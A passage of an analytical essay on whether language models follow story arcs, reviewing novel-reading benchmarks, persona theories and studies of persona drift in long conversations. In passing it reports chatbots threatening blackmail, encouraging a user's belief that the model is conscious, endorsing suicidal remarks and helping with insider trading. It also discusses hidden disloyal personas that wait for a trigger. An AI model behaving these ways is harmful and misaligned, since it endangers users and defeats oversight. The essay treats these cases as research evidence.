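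| Method | DetectiveQA | NovelQA | LiteraryQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much of the book as fits | 33.7% | 51.8% | 60.2% |
| Tree of Agents | 38.8% | 58.1% | 68.1% |
| Storyline tree | 40.3% | 60.3% | 69.2% |

The tree scored seven to nine points higher than plain reading, but only one or two points higher than the rival method, which has no map of the plot. Retrieving more text did not match the tree's gains. With the smaller Qwen3 model, ordinary retrieval scored 49.8% on NovelQA whether it used 20 scenes or 200.

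In the NovelQA results, the tree mainly helped the model find local facts. Compared with Tree of Agents, the smaller model scored nine points higher on single-hop questions and ten points higher on questions about details, but a fraction of a point lower on multi-hop questions and four points lower on questions about relationships. This doesn't support Ou and Lapata's argument that the tree helps most when a question requires connecting evidence from across the story. The results may understate the tree's benefit, however, because NovelQA includes many counting questions, which a map of the plot can't help answer.

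A tree also shares a weakness with merged summaries. If the model treats Pell's walk as ordinary when it describes the scene, no storyline will connect the walk with the hull, and nothing in the tree will lead back to the original scene, even though it is still available.

*SCOUT* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a model search and read the raw text freely, without a map. The model writes down short statements with their sources and periodically checks what information is still missing. It then answers from these notes alone, much like the models that recited before solving a problem. In tests on novels, program code and other long documents, this method matched the leading long-context models while using up to eight times fewer tokens. It assumes that any question depends on only a small part of the text. That is true of Pell's four details, but a model can only note them if it treats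 him as a suspect.

### What happens when the model gets the right chapters

In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence of where the difficulty lies. They work for Pocket FM, which publishes serial fiction, and built a memory system to help writers keep track of long stories. After each chapter, a model records who knows what, where objects are, how relationships have changed and which promises to the reader are still unfulfilled. It also records when each event happened and when the reader learned of it. When a writer asks a question, a program selects the matching records and those linked to them in a network of facts.

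The main test had 176 questions about five 50-chapter serials. Every question depends on at least two chapters. Claude Opus 4.8 answered them all, with different material each time.

| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The full chapters that contain the evidence | 100% |
| Records selected by Narrative World Model | 89.8% |
| All chapters up to that point, about 80,000 tokens | 85.2% |
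| Facts selected by Graphiti, a general-purpose memory | 57.4% |
| Passages from ordinary retrieval | 17.6% |

The model made no mistakes when given only the chapters it needed, which usually came to just a few thousand tokens. When given all the chapters so far, it missed 26 questions, even though all the evidence was there. Saifullah and colleagues attribute the mistakes to the surrounding text and the tendency to lose track of the middle of a long text, but they didn't check whether the missed evidence was in the middle. The model did better with the selected records than with the full chapters, but the difference is small enough to be chance.

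The memory works because it breaks chapters into small records and selects those that fit the question. The special categories for stories don't seem to be what makes it work, since removing the labels from the selected records left accuracy about the same.

The perfect score is weak evidence that a strong model of 2026 can easily combine evidence from several chapters and that the whole difficulty lies in picking the right ones, because the way the questions were made and scored made a perfect score likely. GPT-5.5 wrote the questions. Opus 4.8 then checked each one against the cited evidence, rejected those whose answers it considered wrong, and later took the test itself. A question whose answer it couldn't derive from the right chapters would therefore probably have been rejected. NovelHopQA similarly dropped questions that its models couldn't answer from the source paragraphs. The scoring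 was also lenient, since an answer could count as correct if it covered half of the important words in the reference answer.

Another filter removed every question that a single retrieved passage could answer. That filter made the test harder for ordinary retrieval in particular, which partly explains its 17.6% score.

The wording of the questions also reveals a good deal. One question is what reversal occurs in a governess's role between chapters 3 and 9, and the answer is that she torments the heroine at first and later begs her for help. The question includes both chapter numbers and the fact that there is a reversal, so the model only has to describe it. A comparable question about the ferry novel would be "How do chapters 15 and 22 change the meaning of Pell's walks in chapter 4?", which hardly any reader would get wrong.

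Models do worse on questions from human readers. GPT-4o missed many of NoCha's pairs even when it had only one short story to read. Opus 4.8 is much stronger and would surely do better, but nobody has published the test that would settle the matter. In that test, people would mark the evidence for claims like NoCha's, and a model would get first the whole book and then only the marked passages. Even a perfect score on the marked passages wouldn't show that the model can recognize evidence on its own. Anyone who gives a model the four passages about Pell has already told it that a man's walk to work is evidence, and noticing that may be the hardest part of understanding the book.

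## What do story-arc accounts say about long conversations?

A model that misses Pell's guilt may still have learned what usually happens to guilty bookkeepers in novels. Story-arc accounts assume that such knowledge also shapes a model's long conversations. But the texts these accounts draw on are mostly about characters, and a model could play a character without following a plot.

### A chatbot as an improviser

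Before developers train it to be an assistant, a language model continues whatever text it gets. In 2022, online writers on AI safety began to describe such a model as a simulator, which can produce any number of characters but isn't one of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies this idea to chatbots. The text that a chatbot continues begins with a description of a character, usually a helpful assistant, and grows with every message. Later messages can add to the description or override it, so a user can steer the chatbot into a different role without meaning to.

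Shanahan and colleagues compare a chatbot's behavior to a game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object at the start and sticks to it, while a model gives answers that fit its earlier ones without ever picking an object. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model may name a different object that also fits. In the same way, a chatbot keeps a range of possible characters open and narrows it as the conversation continues. By this reasoning, many endings would still be possible at turn 10, and the model would not have settled on one.

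Chatbots learn plots from their training data, which Shanahan and colleagues say contain "a rich trove of narrative structure". A chatbot in a conversation that resembles a love triangle may start to play the rejected lover, and one that a user threatens may play the rogue AI of science fiction. In February 2023, users reported that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had threatened blackmail and declared its love. But Shanahan and colleagues liken a chatbot to an improviser rather than an actor with a script, and an improviser knows many stock scenes but doesn't need to know how the evening will end. They focus on models without assistant training and consider it unclear how well the comparison holds for models with it.

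### The Waluigi effect

Nardo (2023) makes the boldest claim about plot in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, which argues that training a chatbot to have some trait makes it easier to bring out the opposite trait. The name comes from Waluigi, the nasty counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. In one example, the chatbot plays Bob, who assures Alice that he hates croissants. A reader who saw this on the first page of a novel might suspect that Bob secretly loves croissants and lives under a regime that forbids them, and might expect him to lead an uprising by the end. Nardo thinks a model makes roughly the same predictions.

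There are three arguments for this. Rules tend to appear in texts where somebody breaks them. Once a text has described a character in detail, specifying the opposite character takes little more description. And stories often give the hero an antagonist with the opposite traits, as when *101 Dalmatians* sets Cruella de Vil against a couple who love dogs.

Nardo also conjectures that the longer a conversation lasts, the more likely the chatbot is to have permanently turned into its opposite. A loyal Bob would never praise croissants, but a disloyal Bob would usually pretend to be loyal. A single remark in favor of croissants therefore rules out the loyal Bob, but the disloyal one remains possible however many loyal remarks he makes. As evidence, the post cites conversations in which Bing became rude and never became polite again. These came from a list of Bing's bad behavior, so they don't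 show how often it turned rude or whether it recovered in other conversations.

Readers who commented on the post found a flaw in the argument. Suppose that the loyal Bob always gives a loyal reply, that the disloyal Bob does so half the time, and that the two are equally likely at the start. After n loyal replies,

probability that Bob is disloyal = 1 / (2ⁿ + 1)

After ten loyal replies, the chance that Bob is disloyal is 1 in 1,025. The chance that he ever reveals himself never exceeds 50%, however long the conversation lasts, because that was the chance he was disloyal to begin with. Half of these revelations would come in the first reply and nearly all of them within ten. In this example, the risk is highest at the start and then fades, whereas twists in stories usually come later.

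Other commenters replied that a model with limited memory forgets old evidence. If it considers only the last ten replies, the probability that Bob is disloyal never falls below 1 in 1,025, and he will eventually turn. But the chance per reply would be 1 in 2,050, so this would take about 2,000 more replies on average. A conversation of 60 turns also fits easily into today's context windows, so a model needn't forget any of it. Nardo suggested that the disloyal characters that survive training hide perfectly until something triggers them, in which case loyal replies are no evidence against disloyalty. Nardo also conceded that the change isn't inevitable, since a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

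The story of Bob's uprising has a plot, but the probability argument requires only two characters who are hard to tell apart. The disloyal one could appear after any line of the conversation, so even if the argument were sound, it would not show that a model follows a story arc.

### Personas with or without a plot

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, describes how a text predictor becomes an assistant. A model first trains on a huge collection of text and learns to imitate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and fictional AIs. Later training refines one of these personas, which the paper calls the Assistant. On this account, anyone predicting what a chatbot will do should ask what the model would expect the Assistant to do.

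A longer version of the essay *the persona selection model*, posted on a discussion forum, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it behaved like the evil Terminator of that film. So a detail of the setting can determine which character a model plays. But the model changed in response to the date, not to events leading up to the change.

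This account could be entirely right even if no conversation followed an arc. In one short passage, however, Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model writes a whole story around the Assistant. They compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad*. The Assistant might be genuinely helpful at first and become corrupt later without having planned to. Any plan would belong to the story's implied author. Marks and colleagues call this "narrative agency" and say it is unclear whether it is really a form of agency.

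They present the persona account as one of several possibilities and are unsure how much of a chatbot's behavior personas explain. The forum version also lists claims the account doesn't make, such as that the Assistant is a single character who is the same in every context. On this account, earlier messages can change which version of the Assistant the model plays.

### Three claims about one conversation

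These texts contain three different claims about what a model does in a conversation, from weakest to strongest:

1. Recent text sets the tone of the next reply.
2. The model recognizes a genre and follows its conventions.
3. The model tracks its place in a whole plot and moves toward a reversal or an ending.

Shanahan and colleagues support the claims about tone and genre, but the improviser they describe doesn't need a plot. Nardo comes closest to the claim about a whole plot, and Marks and colleagues mention it as a possibility.

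Suppose Dana is opening a café with a partner, Felix, and asks a chatbot for help. The first 20 turns are about permits and ovens. At turn 21, she mentions that Felix won't show her the accounts. From then until turn 50, she confides in the chatbot more and more, eventually calling it the only one she can trust. At turn 51 she returns to practical matters, and at turn 60 she asks how much to charge for a cup of coffee.

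| Claim | Prediction for turn 60 |
|---|---|
| Tone | A plain answer about costs and margins, because the latest messages have been practical |
| Genre | An answer that fits a tale of betrayal, such as advice to keep the prices from Felix |
| Whole plot | A higher chance of a twist, such as the chatbot turning on Dana or admitting that it misled her about Felix |

A strange answer at turn 60 would not be enough to decide between these claims. If Dana had, at turn 59, accused the chatbot of lying, a hostile reply would only show that it had matched her tone.

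Changing the earlier turns would be more informative. If tone is all that matters, deleting the first 50 turns should hardly affect the answer. If genre matters, deleting those turns should remove the suspicion of Felix, but shuffling Dana's confidences should not, because all the signs of a betrayal story would still be there. The order should matter much only if the model tracks a plot, and only then should a twist be more likely at turn 60 than at turn 25 after equally practical messages.

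The claim about a whole plot also faces a difficulty the others don't, because a chatbot usually can't know whether turn 60 is near the beginning or the end of a conversation. A reader of a novel can see how many pages are left, but a chatbot would have to judge from the events alone how far the story had got. Of these abilities, only that one depends much on understanding whole stories.

### Drift away from the assistant

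Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured how far chatbots move from their usual persona during a conversation. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They had each model answer questions in up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers inside a model as it writes.
2. They subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the model's normal behavior. The result is a direction, the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how closely its current state resembles that of the usual assistant.
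3. They had another model play the user in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns each, and calculated the position after every reply.

The models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but drifted far from it when the user talked about emotional problems, as in therapy, or about the nature of AI. All three models did this, whichever of three other models played the user.

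These results show drift, but the published averages couldn't easily show a plot. If every conversation had a sudden reversal, but at a different turn, the average would still slope gently. A model's position on the axis also reveals little about which character it has become. Lu and colleagues found that the roles of angel and demon were about equally far from the assistant, so even a dramatic change from angel to demon might barely change the model's position. We also can't tell from 15 turns what happens at turn 60.

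The researchers also tested what predicts a model's position. The user's latest message alone accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last reply. They conclude that position depends mostly on the latest message and not on the model's previous position. The 10% is unsurprising, because the size of a move also depends on the message before the latest one. The earlier conversation still has an indirect influence, because the user's messages respond to it, but the results are broadly what one would expect if recent text sets the tone.

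One conversation went in the opposite direction to Nardo's prediction. In the first message, the user told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it did. Questions about the broker's past moved Qwen further from the assistant role, while requests for explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research, moved it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was within its normal range again. When the user then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts, although it had gone along with the earlier unethical requests. One conversation proves little, but this one shows that a chatbot can return from a bad role.

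Some of the other conversations look more like stories. In one, the user insists that Qwen is becoming conscious. Qwen is cautious at first, but the user keeps objecting. By the time the user mentions that relatives are worried, Qwen is encouraging the user's beliefs and calls the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". The events build toward a climax, but the user pushed them along at every step. In these case studies, a person or another model played the user and deliberately behaved in ways that might lead to trouble, so the arc may have come from whoever played the user.

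Lu and colleagues note that none of the three models they studied was among the most capable, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Leading models of late 2026 may drift less, or differently.

### Getting lost in a task

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well models perform tasks over a conversation. They split complete task instructions into pieces, and a simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The study covered more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and database queries.

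In one of the tasks, Jay wants 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes. A model that is given all of this in one message can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the melting is mentioned only in the last message, the model may already have answered "three hours" and then has to correct it.

The models averaged 90% with complete instructions and 65% when the information came in pieces. In the second case, their best attempts were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst attempts was much larger. Laban and colleagues found that models guessed missing details, proposed final answers too early, relied too much on those answers, and tended not to recover after a mistake.

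These results show no sign of a plot. Scores fell even in conversations of two turns, which are too short for a set-up and a reversal. A model that keeps its first answer also fails to change course, as a character would at a turning point. However, the study wasn't designed to detect arcs, and its tasks gave models little reason to produce one.

The cause of the drop is in dispute. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that models are able to do these tasks but misread what the user wants, an explanation that doesn't involve a plot shape either. The paper reports a method that considerably reduces the drop across a range of models.

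### Simpler explanations of drift

Imitation may explain much of what looks like a story. Language models are good at continuing patterns, and a model's own replies become part of the text it continues. If Dana's chatbot answers warmly at turn 30, a warm answer at turn 31 becomes more likely. Imitation would also explain why Bing stayed rude once it had started, and this explanation doesn't need heroes and villains.

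Lu and colleagues found evidence that a role carries over to the next turn. They had models play a role in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first reply was from the usual assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Laban and colleagues found that models stick to their early answers, which may be another example of this carryover. But if models only imitated the earlier conversation, we would expect it to continue or intensify, so imitation alone can't explain a real reversal.

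A second possibility is that a chatbot's initial instructions lose their influence. Developers often describe the persona they want in a system prompt, a text that comes before the conversation. Lu and colleagues cite a study by Li and others in which models strayed from such a persona within a few turns because their attention to the prompt weakened as the conversation grew. This would make models drift gradually from the persona in conversations on any subject.

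Fading system prompt instructions can't explain the drift on the Assistant Axis, because the models in those conversations had no system prompt. The models also drifted much less when the subject was coding than when it was the user's feelings, so the number of turns can't be the main cause.

Pressure from the user fits those results better. The messages that moved models furthest from the assistant persona demanded that they reflect on their own nature, asked them to write in a particular voice or revealed emotional distress. Requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations kept them close to it. If pressure is the cause, a chatbot should drift when the user pushes and return when the user stops, as Qwen did in the conversation about insider trading.

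User pressure seems to do harm partly by shifting the model into another persona. Lu and colleagues replayed several of the worst conversations with the same user messages, but kept the model's activations from moving too far from those typical of the assistant persona. Qwen then stopped encouraging the user who believed it was conscious, and Llama responded to another user's suicidal remarks as a sign of distress instead of endorsing them.

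These explanations can all be true at once, and replaying Dana's conversation with changes would help separate them. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with neutral ones would prevent it from imitating its own earlier behavior. Repeating the system prompt every few turns would keep the instructions recent, and rewriting Dana's messages in a neutral tone would remove the pressure. If the chatbot still turned on her around turn 60 after all three changes, and turned on her later when the same events were spread over 120 turns, a plot would be the better explanation.

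## Do the limits on reading novels count against story-arc accounts?

Nobody seems to have published replays like the ones suggested for Dana's conversation, so the evidence on story arcs is mostly indirect. The poor results on novels suggest this argument against them:

1. To follow a story arc through a conversation, a model has to track its place in the whole story.
2. Models track whole stories poorly.
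3. Story arcs therefore don't steer long conversations.

The argument that limits on reading novels count against story-arc accounts fails as it stands. Tests of how models write stories are stronger evidence against those accounts than tests of how they read them, but only against the claim that a model moves through a whole plot.

### How much does a model need to track?

Of the three claims about tone, genre and whole plot, only the one about whole plot requires a model to track its place in a story, and even that may require less knowledge than the tests on novels measure. A romance reader still expects the couple to end up together after forgetting what the heroine's sister does for a living. NoCha and NovelQA test knowledge of particular facts, which a reader can get wrong while still knowing the general shape of the story. In Dana's conversation, a partner who hides the accounts and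 a woman who trusts only her chatbot are enough to suggest a betrayal, even if the chatbot forgets everything about ovens and permits.

Models know stock plots. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared stories by ten models with stories people posted on an online writing forum. The models' stories resembled each other more than the people's did, and the leading models converged on one generic kind of narrative. Elkins (2026), in *The AI-Fiction Paradox*, cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers of 11,800 stories from a single model. The stories overwhelmingly had the same plot, in which somebody lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organizing community events.

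This is a problem for anyone who predicts a dark twist. If Dana's chatbot followed the plot that models write most readily, it would urge her to make up with Felix and hold a street party. A darker plot might become more likely after 30 turns of growing mistrust, but no published study seems to have tested this.

Stock plots may not come from fiction, either. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) sampled 20,000 stories from four models and found that 11 words, including "Elias" and "clockmaker", turned up in 88.3% of them. These words are uncommon in published literature and in the text that models first train on, but they do occur in preference data, the examples of better and worse answers that developers use in later training. If plots spread the same way these words do, which is only a guess, a chatbot could follow an arc it never learned from novels.

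A model moving through a plot would also need some estimate of how much of the story is left. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers a hint of this ability. A simple program could partly predict from a model's activations how far the model had got through a piece of step-by-step reasoning, though the signal was weaker in longer pieces. This may not carry over to conversations, because a model's own output determines when its reasoning stops, whereas Dana decides when the conversation ends.

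### A conversation is shorter than a novel

A 50-turn conversation, at 400 tokens for each message and its reply, is 20,000 tokens long, about half the length of *The Old Man and the Sea* and a sixth of the average book in NoCha. Even if Hamilton and colleagues were right that models lose track after 64,000 tokens, this wouldn't matter until turn 160. Much of the evidence that models track whole stories poorly comes from 2024 models, and newer ones do better.

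Conversations are shorter than novels, which gives us one less reason to expect models to have trouble following them. But models also made many mistakes on single short stories and chapter-length fairy tales, so we can't conclude from a conversation's length that models follow it well.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*. They turned the synopses of 100 films into interactive stories:

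1. Each film gets a list of facts that are true at the start, an ordered list of about 15 plot steps, and about 12 fixed rules. A rule may require one event to come before another, or name a goal that the player has to reach.
2. One model narrates, with the full list of plot steps in its prompt.
3. Another model plays a character and tries to break the story. As Tony Stark in *Iron Man*, for example, it might try to fly away in armor that he hasn't built yet.
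4. After each reply, a third model checks whether the narrator has contradicted a fact, broken a rule or ignored the player. A confirmed error ends the run.

GPT-5.2 did best of the six models tested. In 42% of the films, it got through 20 turns without an error. If the risk of error was the same in every turn, this means it handled about 96% of turns correctly.

The stories advanced little, which matters more for story arcs. GPT-5.2's runs lasted 33 turns on average and covered about 10% of the plot steps. DeepSeek-V3.2 covered 15% in 16 turns. The hostile player was only part of the reason. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini covered 22% of the steps instead of 17%, and it never reached all of a film's goals in 100 attempts.

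One of the researchers narrated *Iron Man* for comparison and led the hostile player through all 13 steps in 19 turns. GPT-5.2 completed one step in 73 turns on the same film. A single run by someone who helped design the test shows only that the task is possible.

These models had a complete plot in the prompt and mostly stalled. A chatbot with no plot in its prompt seems even less likely to take a user from set-up to reversal, though Ma and colleagues did not test this. Their test would also miss some arcs, because it would count a model that followed its own plot as failing. They suspect that narrators often give in to the player's version of events to be helpful. That would fit Lu and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's persona depends mostly on the user's latest message.

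### Continuing a story

In most tests on novels, models answer questions about a finished text, whereas a chatbot in conversation continues an unfinished one. People can often continue a story even if they would fail an exam on it, and the same could be true of models. Tests of story writing are therefore more relevant to conversations than tests of reading.

For *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked models for 2,000 stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words each. Another model, o4-mini, then checked the stories for contradictions, such as a character whose name changes or a Victorian lady with an iPhone.

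| Model | Average length of story in words | Errors found per 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.71 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.45 |

By this count, GPT-5 makes about one error in 88,000 words, close to the length of a novel. The real rate is higher because the checker misses some errors. When Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in other stories, the checker found 550. Two professional novelists found only 171, so human readers would miss most of these errors.

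The choice of checker matters even more. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) used prompts from the same collection but a different checker. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, had 5.4 errors per 10,000 words when it wrote a story in one go, almost 50 times GPT-5's figure. Luna is surely not 50 times worse than GPT-5, so most of the difference probably comes from the checker. Scores from the two studies can't be compared, and neither study gives a reliable absolute rate.

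Comparisons within each study are more useful. Li and colleagues found that errors increased roughly in proportion to a story's length, with no sudden jump at any particular length. On average, contradictions about geography came 31% of a story's length after the fact they contradicted, which would be about 15 turns in a 50-turn conversation.

Wan and Chen had models write stories of up to 100,000 words, slightly longer than a typical new novel. The models followed a chapter outline and, after each chapter, updated notes on the characters, past events and setups that were still unresolved. As the target length rose from 10,000 to 100,000 words, GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate near the end of the story rose from 6.8 to 7.2 per 10,000 words with the notes, and from 6.7 to 9.4 with an ordinary running summary instead. In a separate trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, removing the notes left more plot threads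 unresolved at the end.

A model can therefore sustain a plot over the length of a novel if it has an outline and keeps notes. Dana's chatbot has neither. Its context window contains the whole conversation, which probably makes up for the missing notes but not the missing outline.

### NarrativeWorldBench

*NarrativeWorldBench* (Mann, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a collapse in performance over long distances. The test uses audio dramas that run for dozens or hundreds of episodes. A model reads the opening episodes and then writes one from much later in the series. The main score measures how well the new episode matches the expected plot beats, which come from a list of 14 that screenwriters use, such as "catalyst", "midpoint" and "all is lost". GPT-5 scored 0.93 when the target was 10 episodes ahead and 0.73 when it was 200 ahead. Scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini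 2.5 Pro fell by about as much.

However, to write episode 210, the model gets only the first 10 episodes and a plan of the scenes in episode 210, with no information about the 199 episodes in between. A human writer would struggle as well, and there is no human score for comparison. The drop therefore shows what happens when most of a story is missing, but the model has all of Dana's conversation.

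Some of the drop could also reflect harder series, because the scores for short and long jumps must come partly from different stories. The 1,204 tasks come from 38 openly licensed series with 80 to 412 episodes and a median of 178, so at least half of the series are too short for a jump of 200 episodes.

Four of the five authors work for Pocket FM, which makes the Narrative World Model memory system, and the fifth is at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They also present their own model, which scores between 0.84 and 0.89 at every distance. Their reference list gives mostly the wrong authors for WritingBench, a widely used writing test, which suggests that other details need checking. Even if every number is right, this benchmark provides very little evidence about whether a chatbot can follow an arc.

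### Planning backward from an ending

Elkins makes a better argument. In good fiction, an event is surprising when it happens and seems inevitable afterwards. Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth Bennet in *Pride and Prejudice*, but a reader who looks back finds that Austen planted clues about Wickham all along. Later events also change what earlier details mean, as the sinking does for Pell's walks. The ferry novel's author either knew about Pell's guilt when writing chapter 4 or added the walks later. A model normally writes from start to finish and can't revise earlier pages, so it has trouble preparing for an ending it hasn't reached.

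In conversation this constraint is absolute. At turn 60, Dana's chatbot can't change what it wrote at turn 10.

Elkins adds several qualifications. Researchers at Anthropic found that a model writing a rhyming couplet chose possible rhymes before it began the line, so models can plan backward over a line or two. Outlines and rounds of revision can supply some of what is missing. Results also depend so much on prompting that a claim about what a model can't do may only describe one way of using it. Elkins cites NoCha's gap between local and whole-book claims as support, but acknowledges that NoCha doesn't measure surprise or inevitability. The gap is also too uncertain to be strong evidence.

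A chatbot doesn't have to write good fiction to fit the whole-plot claim, though. If it turned on Dana at turn 60 without any preparation, the twist would be poor, but it would still be the kind of reversal that the claim predicts. The difficulty of planning backward counts only against the stronger idea that a distant ending shapes earlier turns, as it would if a chatbot won Dana's trust for 50 turns because the story ends with it betraying her.

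Evidence from inside models also suggests that they don't plan far ahead. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looked for planning in Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For instance, a model that is about to write "accountant" has to choose "an" instead of "a" first. Larger models planned more, but even they seldom planned far ahead.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, asked a similar question about whole stories. They had four open-weight models write 500 stories each. Another model picked out the main events, about 12 per story, and labeled each one according to whether it changed a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. The researchers could predict the labels of at least the next four events from a model's activations at the end of one event, and these predictions were better than ones based only on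 how common each label was.

The activations clearly beat predictions from the text alone only for the next event, so they don't clearly show a plan spanning four events, which is a third of a story. For later events, there was no reliable sign that a model's activations held more information about what was coming than the text did. A longer plan might exist in a form that the simple predictors couldn't detect, and the labels are too coarse to distinguish a reversal from any other change in a relationship.

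### Parts of a model that respond to stories

Models do have internal features that matter especially for stories. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (*Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, October 2026) looked for them in three small models without assistant training, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They used short texts, rated for how strongly each text involves characters, a sequence of events and a world a reader can imagine. They then picked out the features that were more active in more story-like texts and switched them off.

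Without these features, the models became worse at predicting stories but hardly worse at predicting other texts. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama 3.1 8B normally described a rider who swerves to avoid a car and falls off. With the features for characters switched off, it wrote that repairing a bicycle requires patience and that the first step is to identify the problem. Accuracy at choosing the right ending for a four-sentence story in English also fell, by six to nine points more than when the researchers switched off the same number of random features.

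These results support the idea that models treat stories as a distinct kind of text, which the genre claim depends on, but they don't show that a model tracks where it is in a plot. Half of the texts used to find the features had 104 words or fewer, about 140 tokens, and a 50-turn conversation is more than 100 times that length. Some of the features may also have little to do with stories, since their automatic descriptions mention only punctuation and sentence endings.

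### What is left of the argument

The limits on reading novels do not count against the claims about tone and genre, and the evidence on stock plots and story features makes the genre claim somewhat more plausible.

The whole-plot claim is weaker than before. When given a plot to follow, models in conversation barely advanced it, and nothing found inside them so far looks like a plan for a distant ending. Their mistakes on novels add little to this evidence. Even if models tracked whole stories poorly, arcs could still influence them. A model could follow an arc but get the timing wrong, just as someone who missed half a film can still expect a showdown.

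The limits on reading novels don't rule out a looser version of the whole-plot claim, in which each event in a conversation might make the next stage of a familiar plot more likely, without any plan for the ending. For example, mistrust would lead to confiding, and confiding to a confrontation. This version requires little more than knowledge of a genre, but it predicts that the order of events matters. No published study seems to have tested this prediction in conversations.

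If poor reading were the only thing keeping chatbots from acting out plots, models that read better should act them out more. Researchers could check this by giving a dozen models a reading test on new novels and the same set of long conversations. If the best readers produced no more twists than the worst, poor reading would not explain why chatbots don't follow story arcs.

### Experiments that would decide

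The other experiments can all start from the same transcript of Dana's conversation, up to her question at turn 60 about the price of coffee. Researchers would change the transcript, have a chatbot answer the question several hundred times, and ask judges who don't know about the change whether each answer contains a twist, such as hostility, a confession or a sudden warning about Felix. None of the predictions in the table has been tested.

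| Change to the transcript | If only tone matters | If genre matters | If the model follows a whole plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle turns 1 to 50 | No effect | Little effect | Fewer twists, because the events no longer build on each other |
| Delete turns 31 to 50 | No effect | Little effect, because Felix still hides the accounts | Fewer twists, because the story has covered less ground |
| State at the start that the conversation will end at turn 60 | No effect | No effect | More twists at turn 60 |
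| Plant a suspicious detail early on | The detail doesn't come up again | It comes up at about the same rate after any delay | It comes up more often after a longer delay |

Shuffling should move only exchanges that make sense on their own. If Dana refers to something she hasn't mentioned yet, the chatbot may be confused for reasons unrelated to plot.

The planted-detail test is the most informative of these. *Codified Foreshadowing-Payoff Text Generation* (Yun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides a model for it, dividing foreshadowing into three parts: a set-up, a trigger that makes the set-up relevant, and a pay-off. In *The Hound of the Baskervilles*, one of Sir Henry's boots disappears (the set-up). Later the investigation uncovers the hound (the trigger), and the reader learns that the thief needed the boot to give the hound Sir Henry's scent (the pay-off).

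In Dana's conversation, the set-up could be a remark that Felix keeps one drawer in the office locked. The trigger could be Dana mentioning in her last message that she has the office to herself that evening. A useful answer about the price of coffee doesn't need to mention the drawer, so if the chatbot brings it up, that counts as a pay-off. In a control version, the drawer is painted blue instead of locked. The delay between the remark and the question could be 5, 10, 20 or 40 turns of practical talk.

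If the chatbot simply forgot the drawer, it would mention the drawer less often after a longer delay. If mentions of the locked drawer rose with the delay but mentions of the blue one didn't, that would be hard to explain without appealing to plot. With 500 answers for each delay, a rise from 5% to 10% would be well outside the margin of error of about three percentage points.

Yun and colleagues also give a reason to watch for pay-offs that come too soon. They took 629 pairs of set-up and pay-off from summaries of 148 books and had models read each summary one sentence at a time, deciding after every sentence whether the pay-off was due. GPT-4.1 mini decided too early in 235 cases and too late in 17. This may not reflect a real tendency to expect pay-offs early. On average, 21 sentences separated the set-up from the pay-off, so a 2% chance of a false alarm at each sentence would produce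 almost as many early decisions. But if chatbots do have such a tendency, a twist would be more likely at turn 15 than at turn 60.

Twists may be so rare in all versions that the experiments can't distinguish between the accounts. Training a chatbot to be helpful could suppress a plot that the model would otherwise continue, so researchers should run the same transcripts through a model without assistant training. If twists depended on order and delay in that model but not in the chatbot, the model would have learned the arc from its pretraining text, and later training would have suppressed it.
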